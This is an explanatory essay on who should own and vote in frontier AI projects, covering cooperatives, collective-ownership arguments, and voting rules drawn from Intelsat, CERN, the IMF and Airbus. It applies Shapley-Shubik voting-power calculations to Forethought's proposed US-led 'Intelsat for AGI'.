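Cooperatives depart furthest from allocating votes by capital. Trebor Scholz popularised the idea of platform cooperatives, which are online services owned by their workers or users, and has argued for extending it to AI. He and other supporters mostly have in mind shared data, shared computing or models for a particular trade, which are smaller projects than a cooperative version of OpenAI.

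READ-COOP, based in Austria, is one of the few cooperatives that train their own models. It runs Transkribus, a service that transcribes historical handwriting. Participants in a European research project with about €8 million in funding set up the cooperative in 2019, and it now charges for its services. It has more than 200 members, including archives, universities and individual researchers. Under European law, each member of this kind of cooperative normally has one vote, however many shares they buy.

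Hansmann would expect a cooperative to do well here because its members all want much the same thing and the models are fairly cheap. Frontier AI costs far more. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost more than €8 million an hour once the suppliers deliver. No cooperative is known to have trained a frontier model.

### What is collective ownership supposed to achieve?

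Sanders and RadicalxChange both argue that AI companies built their models from humanity's shared knowledge. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political scientist Markus Furendal (2024) examines this argument and three others. He thinks the best version of it treats training data as a commons, like land that once belonged to everyone, and holds that companies that fence it off owe everyone else compensation.

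A critic can answer that copying a website leaves it there for the next company, so nobody has lost anything. Furendal replies that the first companies had a unique opportunity to collect decades of human writing cheaply, before machine-written pages began filling the web and threatening the newspapers that paid people to write well. This reply depends on human writing staying valuable for training, but companies have since made wide use of machine-written data.

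Furendal concludes that, even if the argument succeeds, it supports only fair compensation, which a basic income or a grant to every citizen could provide. The argument could justify the $1,000 payments in Sanders's bill, but not the commissioners' votes. It would also justify payments to people in other countries, who wrote much of the web and would get nothing from an American fund.

Furendal also considers the worry that automation will reduce revenue from the wage taxes that fund welfare. Taxes on capital could replace them, but he thinks dividends have a political advantage because people regard them as their own money rather than a handout. Sanders's bill would lose some of this advantage because it would take the shares through a tax, which many shareholders would call expropriation.

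The arguments from democracy are more relevant to control. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, but under private ownership they can only react to what companies do. Furendal's most compelling argument is that AI companies could become so powerful that they weaken the governments meant to regulate them. Sharing the profits would not solve this, and companies might be able to undermine any new rules.

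A legislature strong enough to take half the shares of every large AI company could presumably regulate those companies too. The best answer to this objection is that Congress would have to act only once, because the public's directors could then see the companies' internal plans and vote on them without a new law for each decision.

Owning the companies could also make the government a worse regulator. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who argues that a government with a stake in AI companies could not regulate them neutrally. Voters might also become less willing to support regulation, because a safety rule that cut the companies' value by a tenth would reduce each American's yearly payment by about $100. RadicalxChange reports that participants in its discussions feared that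 people who were paid to own AI might stop objecting to how companies used it.

### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Who votes | How they get votes | Who elects the board | Where capital comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | By buying shares | Shareholders, perhaps with unequal votes | Share sales |
| Sanders's bill | Seven commissioners and private shareholders | The commissioners through a tax, the others by buying shares | Both, with half the votes each | Share sales, with free matching shares for the public |
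| Data equity | Not settled | By supplying data, if the shares carry votes | Not settled | Investors, as now |
| Employee voting shares | Staff and investors | By working for the firm or buying shares | Both | Share sales |
| Stakeholder council | Experts and members of the public | By selection for the council | Shareholders, with one seat for the council | Share sales |
| Cooperative | Members, one vote each | By joining | Members | Members' payments, retained profits and loans |

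Bostrom's model depends most on whether small stakes can give people real influence, and sometimes they can. In 2021, Engine No. 1, an investment fund that owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the oil company's board by persuading much larger funds to support its candidates. The campaign could succeed because ExxonMobil had one share, one vote and no controlling shareholder. It would fail at Anthropic. The votes attached to shares therefore matter more for spreading control than the number of people who own them.

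The proposals also differ on who would count as a member. Bostrom would include anyone who can afford a share, Sanders would include all Americans but nobody else, and data equity would include anyone whose work trained a model. A cooperative could let everyone on earth join, which would come closest to including all the people at risk. But Indians and Chinese make up about a third of the world's population, and an American government seems very unlikely to let them have a third of the votes in a company it considered vital to national security. A host government may therefore be most likely to override the most inclusive membership.

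A firm that gave each member one vote would also have to pay to train frontier models. A cooperative that charged $100 to join would need more than a billion members to match the $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed. If its members were Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers, they would have to contribute an average of $9 million each.

A cooperative could instead sell investors shares without votes. This seems more plausible now that investors have bought Anthropic shares with so little influence. But those investors were relying on founders who each had about $20 billion in the company, and members of a cooperative would have much less reason to protect its profits. If 100 million members voted for a price cut that saved each of them $50 a year, investors could lose $5 billion a year. Investors would probably demand a guaranteed dividend or a veto over prices before buying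 shares, and either would leave members with less to decide.

Cooperatives have a better chance if they adapt models that others have trained. The best open models are only a few months behind the closed ones, and members could customise one for a small fraction of the cost of training their own. They would control how they used AI but would have no vote in the companies that build the most capable models.

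## Voting rules for AI projects shared by several states or firms

Countries that cannot afford to build frontier AI alone could build it together, but they would have to divide the votes either equally or in proportion to what each country pays. If they chose badly, members could find it hard to leave. A shareholder who keeps losing votes can sell their shares, but a country that gave up its own AI programme to join might have to rebuild it from scratch.

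Governments have run expensive or important projects together before, and have answered this question in very different ways.

### Intelsat: votes by use

In 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat based each country's votes on its expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres. Counting these domestic calls favoured the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent from then on.

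The United States could therefore block any decision, but it could not pass every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the votes on top of America's. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 per cent, so with their support the United States could then overrule all the Europeans on these decisions. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

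America got these terms because it had the best satellite technology. It expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation, so it kept them and the United Nations out of the talks. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised they couldn't. They accepted America's majority in return for a promise to renegotiate later.

The permanent treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), took effect in 1973. It divided power among three bodies:

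- In the Assembly of Parties, each member state had one vote, and decisions of substance needed two-thirds of those voting.
- In the Meeting of Signatories, each telecommunications body that had invested in Intelsat had one vote, with the same two-thirds rule. (A state could invest directly or choose a telephone company to do it.)
- On the Board of Governors, which had about 20 members plus up to five for regional groups of small investors, votes followed investment. Each signatory's investment in turn followed its share of the traffic.

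Intelsat's board ran the business. The treaty called the assembly the principal organ, but on general policy it mostly gave views and recommendations. Intelsat was therefore fairly similar to a dairy cooperative that gives farmers votes according to how much milk they deliver.

No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the board's votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. If the board could not agree unanimously, a proposal on a question of substance needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held.

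On a board of 20 where the United States had 40 per cent of the vote, the other governors could not reach two-thirds without it. But 17 governors could overrule it whatever their share of the vote, so the United States needed three allies to block a proposal. Amending the treaty similarly required either two-thirds of the states with two-thirds of the investment, or 85 per cent of the states regardless of investment.

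### How Intelsat became a company

Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in developing countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The United States had supported Intelsat partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it lost much of that motive when the war ended. According to Forethought, privatisation followed largely because developed countries no longer supported the old arrangement.

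In July 2001, Intelsat transferred its satellites and most of its other assets to a new company in Bermuda, and the bodies that had invested in Intelsat became the company's shareholders. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to check that the company kept serving countries that depended on it. Private equity funds bought the company in 2005.

Hansmann's theory fits this history well. Customers owned a supplier that could have exploited them, and they gave up ownership once they could buy elsewhere, much as American merchants gave up their canals. Customers of a shared AI project might do the same if rivals caught up with it, but if it stayed far ahead, they would still need protection decades later.

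### CERN: one vote for each state

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote however much it pays. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), as amended in 1971, each country's contribution depends on its average national income over three years. Germany pays roughly a fifth of the budget and has one of about 25 votes.

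Larger contributors have some protection. A simple majority settles ordinary matters, but the budget needs approval from two-thirds of the states voting. New programmes and the scale of contributions need approval from two-thirds of all members, and the same majority can cap the share of a programme's cost that any one country pays. Members can opt out of some programmes, and then pay nothing towards them and normally cannot vote on them. A country that owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years loses its vote, unless the others excuse it. Admitting a new member requires unanimity, and amending the convention requires every member's acceptance.

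Equal votes probably work at CERN partly because its members have little to fight over. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, so a country that loses a vote can still use the results. A frontier AI project, by contrast, would produce something that its members could sell, keep secret or use against each other.

### The IMF: votes by money, plus a few for everyone

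The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency, combines the two approaches. Each member's quota determines how much it pays in and most of its votes, but every member also receives the same number of "basic" votes. Originally, a country had 250 basic votes, plus one other vote for every $100,000 of its quota. The number of basic votes stayed fixed while quotas grew, so their share of the total fell from about 11 per cent to about 2 per cent.

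In 2008, IMF members agreed to set basic votes permanently at 5.502 per cent of the total. According to an IMF report, one aim was to strengthen the voice of low-income countries. The effect is small because, with 191 members, each country's basic votes come to about 0.03 per cent of the total, whereas the United States has about 16.5 per cent.

The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF, which is enough to veto any change in quotas. The IMF's current articles, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, require 85 per cent of the votes for such a change, and the other members together have only about 83.5 per cent. The original articles, in the US Statutes at Large, required 80 per cent and the consent of any country whose quota would change. With its present share, the United States could not block an 80 per cent majority alone.

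Amending the IMF's articles requires three-fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes, according to its list of special majorities. This also gives the United States a veto, which it can exercise simply by not acting. In 2010, members agreed on a reform that moved quotas towards emerging economies, but it took effect only in 2016, mainly because the US Congress did not approve it until the end of 2015.

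### How much a vote is worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose that five countries pay 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of a project's capital, and that a proposal needs more than half the capital behind it. Call the countries A to E, from largest to smallest. The smallest groups that can pass a proposal are:

- A and B, with 65 per cent
- A and C, with 55 per cent
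- A and D, with 52 per cent
- B, C and D, with 52 per cent.

Every other winning group consists of one of these and some extra members. B, C and D have equal power, because each can win with A alone or with the other two, even though B pays more than twice as much as D. E has no power, because its vote can never change a result. A and E together have only 48 per cent, and so do B, C and E.

The Shapley-Shubik index measures a member's voting power. When members join a group one at a time, one member's arrival turns it from a losing group into a winning one. A member's index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival does this.

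E never makes the difference, so it can be left out. Among the other four, A makes the difference if it arrives second or third. If it arrives first, it still needs a partner, and if it arrives fourth, B, C and D have already won. A therefore makes the difference in half of the orders, and B, C and D share the other half equally, so the index is 1/2 for A, 1/6 each for B, C and D, and 0 for E. If each country had one vote, each would have an index of 1/5.

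From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in the council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so they could never be exactly one vote short, and Luxembourg's vote could not change the result under this rule. On some matters, the treaty also required the support of four of the six countries. France, Germany and Italy then needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg.

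The same remedy works in the example. If a proposal needs more than half the capital and at least three of the five members, A and B can no longer pass it alone, but they can with E. Adding E also lets A and C, or A and D, pass it. The table compares this combined majority with other rules, and its second column shows how many of the 31 possible groups of members could pass a proposal.

| Rule | Winning groups | A | B | C | D | E |
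|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the capital | 16 | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| More than half the capital and three members | 13 | 35% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| Two-thirds of the capital | 9 | 53% | 20% | 12% | 12% | 3% |
| One vote each, simple majority | 16 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unanimity | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In this example, requiring two-thirds of the capital mostly helps A, which gains a veto, although the rule sounds like a way to protect small members. Basic votes on the IMF's scale would not help E either. If the members shared 5.502 per cent of the votes equally and divided the rest by capital, the same groups would win as before. The equal part would have to exceed a sixth of all votes before E's vote mattered.

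The index is the same whether members with one vote each decide by simple majority or unanimity, though a project that needs unanimity will get much less done. It also treats every order as equally likely, but countries have regular allies. If C and D always voted together, any two of A, B and the C–D pair could win. B's index would rise from a sixth to a third, and C and D would gain nothing from their alliance.

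### An American majority with limits

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" led by the United States. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to producing advanced chips. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build AGI.

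Votes would follow equity:

- The United States would hold 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them.
- Countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own would share 10 per cent, half of it equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries could vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. By the Shapley-Shubik measure, it would have all the power over these decisions. Major decisions, such as what values to give the models, when to deploy one and whether to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

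The plan gives the United States this much power because its author thinks that the United States would otherwise build AGI without the others. According to Forethought's summary, allies can get most of the benefits of an international project through real influence over a few decisions. Leaving everything else to the United States would make the plan easier to agree on and less bureaucratic. The main benefits would be a period without competitors, in which the project could slow down if necessary, and a lower risk that one government uses AGI to become a dictatorship.

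The requirement for two-thirds of the founders matters because the United States might otherwise be able to reach two-thirds of the votes alone. The founders, including America, would together hold 67 per cent of the equity, so if every share counted, America would need nearly all the others, or some outside investors, to reach two-thirds. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent as non-voting shares, and the project counted only voting shares, America would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. It would then need five other founders only because of the founders' requirement. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that requirement out and asks only for two-thirds of the votes, so governments that used the draft unchanged could lose most of the protection the plan is meant to give them.

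Votes would also give members little control if the host government could seize the project. Forethought therefore suggests putting half the computing outside the United States, giving leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, and splitting the encrypted weights among the founders so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the model. It recognises that this may not be technically feasible. The project would also have to unlock a model to use it, and the host might then be able to copy it.

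Like Intelsat's first agreement, this one would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In the 1960s, both sides expected America's lead to shrink, so Europeans could reasonably hope for better terms later. America's lead in AI might grow instead, which could leave allies who accepted a weak position now with even less bargaining power in the renegotiation. They therefore have good reason to insist that the temporary agreement include the protections they want.

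### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the blueprint, which has 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

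The blueprint leaves the choice of voting rule to the founding members. It says they should avoid slow consensus and give the project's managers a lot of freedom, with member states supervising them. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff. They might all receive equal rights to use the models, or rights in proportion to what they put in. The blueprint mentions CERN's proportional contributions as a possible framework.

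Its argument for joint ownership is close to Hansmann's. A country that merely buys AI from an American or Chinese supplier could lose access, receive worse models than the supplier's own country, or have its sensitive data copied. If this happens, citizens cannot switch to a different tax office or public health service the way a company can change suppliers. A country that avoids these risks by using less AI may fall behind economically and militarily.

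A document meant to bring governments together can understandably leave the voting rule open, but the governments would need to settle it before anybody pays. Contributions in kind make this harder. If votes depend on contributions, Germany and Canada would have to agree on how many votes to give for a thousand researchers and how many for a data centre.

The cost may also be higher than the blueprint's projection of about $21 billion for the leading computing cluster in 2028. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals alone will cost about five times that much every year, though Anthropic also uses its computing to serve customers. The more money a project needs, the more its richest members can demand in return.

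### Who would join?

Hansmann's test suggests that bridge powers would make better joint owners than a group that includes the United States. They all want reliable access and none leads the industry, so they would probably agree on more. They would still argue about where to put the laboratories, and a country with its own AI company might not want the project to compete with it.

Each voting rule would put off different countries:

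- With one vote each, the United States would probably refuse to join, because it could build AGI without asking anyone. Among bridge powers, the largest contributor has less choice and might accept equal votes.
- If one country held most of the votes, China would probably refuse, and so might any other country that could build its own models. Countries with no realistic alternative might still join for access and a share of the profits.
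- If votes followed capital and no country had a majority, the smallest contributors might find themselves in E's position and prefer to be customers.
- With unanimity, countries that feared falling behind would hesitate, since any member could delay the project.

Votes based on capital undervalue members whose main contribution isn't money. The Netherlands could supply only a small part of the funding, but the Dutch company ASML makes machines that are needed to produce advanced chips and currently have no substitute. A rule that ignored this would probably not last, because the Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines. Forethought partly addresses this by counting founders as well as equity.

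The countries most at risk as customers are often too poor to become owners. If every country qualified for the free equity in Forethought's plan, Kenya would get roughly 0.06 per cent. It would also get access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, but it would have almost no say in whether they kept the promise. (Under Bostrom's plan for a listed company, it could buy votes, but only if it had the money.)

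### Firms as members

Companies that shared an AI project would face the same problem, and competing for customers would complicate it. Airbus shows how this can go wrong. From 1979 it was a partnership of four aircraft makers. The French and German companies each held 37.9 per cent, the British company held 20 per cent and the Spanish company held 4.2 per cent. Under a simple majority of shares, the first three would have had equal power and the Spanish company would have had none.

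The bigger difficulty was that Airbus's partners also made the parts for its planes. Each partner gained by charging the partnership more for its own work, just as Google would gain by overcharging Anthropic for computing. In 2001, Airbus became a single company that owned the factories.

If AI companies trained a frontier model together, the one with the best research would have little reason to accept equal votes, and the others would be wary of depending on a competitor with a majority of the votes. Competition authorities might also object. A joint project to test models for dangerous abilities would be much easier to run with one vote each, because it would cost less and every member could use the results without taking anything from the others, as CERN's members can.

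### The largest payer against the rest

The largest contributor can fairly object that equal votes would let others spend its money. Suppose that the five countries in the example have one vote each and are considering a $10 billion laboratory, with costs divided as before. The laboratory would be worth $2 billion each to C, D and E, and nothing to A or B. C, D and E would pay $3.5 billion between them, so they approve it by three votes to two. The laboratory costs $10 billion and produces $6 billion of benefits, and A loses $4 billion.

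Small members can make the same complaint about voting by capital. Suppose another $10 billion laboratory would be worth $5 billion to A, $1.5 billion to D and nothing to B, C and E. After paying their shares, A gains $1 billion and D gains $300 million, so they pass the proposal with their 52 per cent of the capital, and B, C and E have to pay the remaining $4.8 billion.

Requiring a majority of capital and a majority of members would block both laboratories, since C, D and E lack the capital to approve the first, and A and D are one member short of approving the second. It would not prevent every deal of this kind, because A could pay E $800 million to cover E's loss on the second laboratory and still come out $200 million ahead. But E could demand that compensation, whereas nobody would have a reason to offer it if votes were by capital alone.

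Small members also argue that their stake in the project is larger than their contribution to it. A rich country that loses access to the project's models might be able to build its own, while a small one might have to run its hospitals and army without them. This is a good argument for guaranteed access, which a treaty could provide without giving every member an equal vote.

The democratic argument for giving each member one vote is weaker between states than within a workplace, because states vary so much in population. If India and New Zealand had one vote each, a New Zealander would have nearly 300 times as much weight as an Indian. Someone who wants people to have an equal say should prefer votes weighted by population, which neither the United States nor most small countries would accept.

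### What happens when nobody can agree

Combined majorities seem the best compromise for a project in which one member pays much more than the others, but they make it harder to decide anything. In the example, the number of groups that can pass a proposal falls from 16 to 13, and each further condition would reduce it again. A veto for a single country is worse, as the IMF's five-year wait for its reform showed. Intelsat's board avoided such a veto by letting all but three of its governors overrule the largest member, though the United States would probably resist this rule for AGI.

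The effect of a deadlock depends on what happens while it lasts. If a model cannot be released until two-thirds of the members approve, disagreement causes delay, which may be the right result when some members think the model is dangerous. But if training continues until two-thirds vote to stop it, just over a third of the members can keep a dangerous project going. A treaty could therefore require a large majority to release a model and let a much smaller group pause its training.

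Forethought does not specify whether one leader could use the kill switches alone. If so, any founding country could shut the project down to win a trade dispute. Suppose each of the nine founders had a 5 per cent chance of doing something like this in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do it is 37 per cent. If two had to act together, the chance that at least two would want to in the same year falls to about 7 per cent. But two governments would take longer than one to respond to a real emergency, so the treaty might let one country stop the project for a few days and require a second to keep it stopped.
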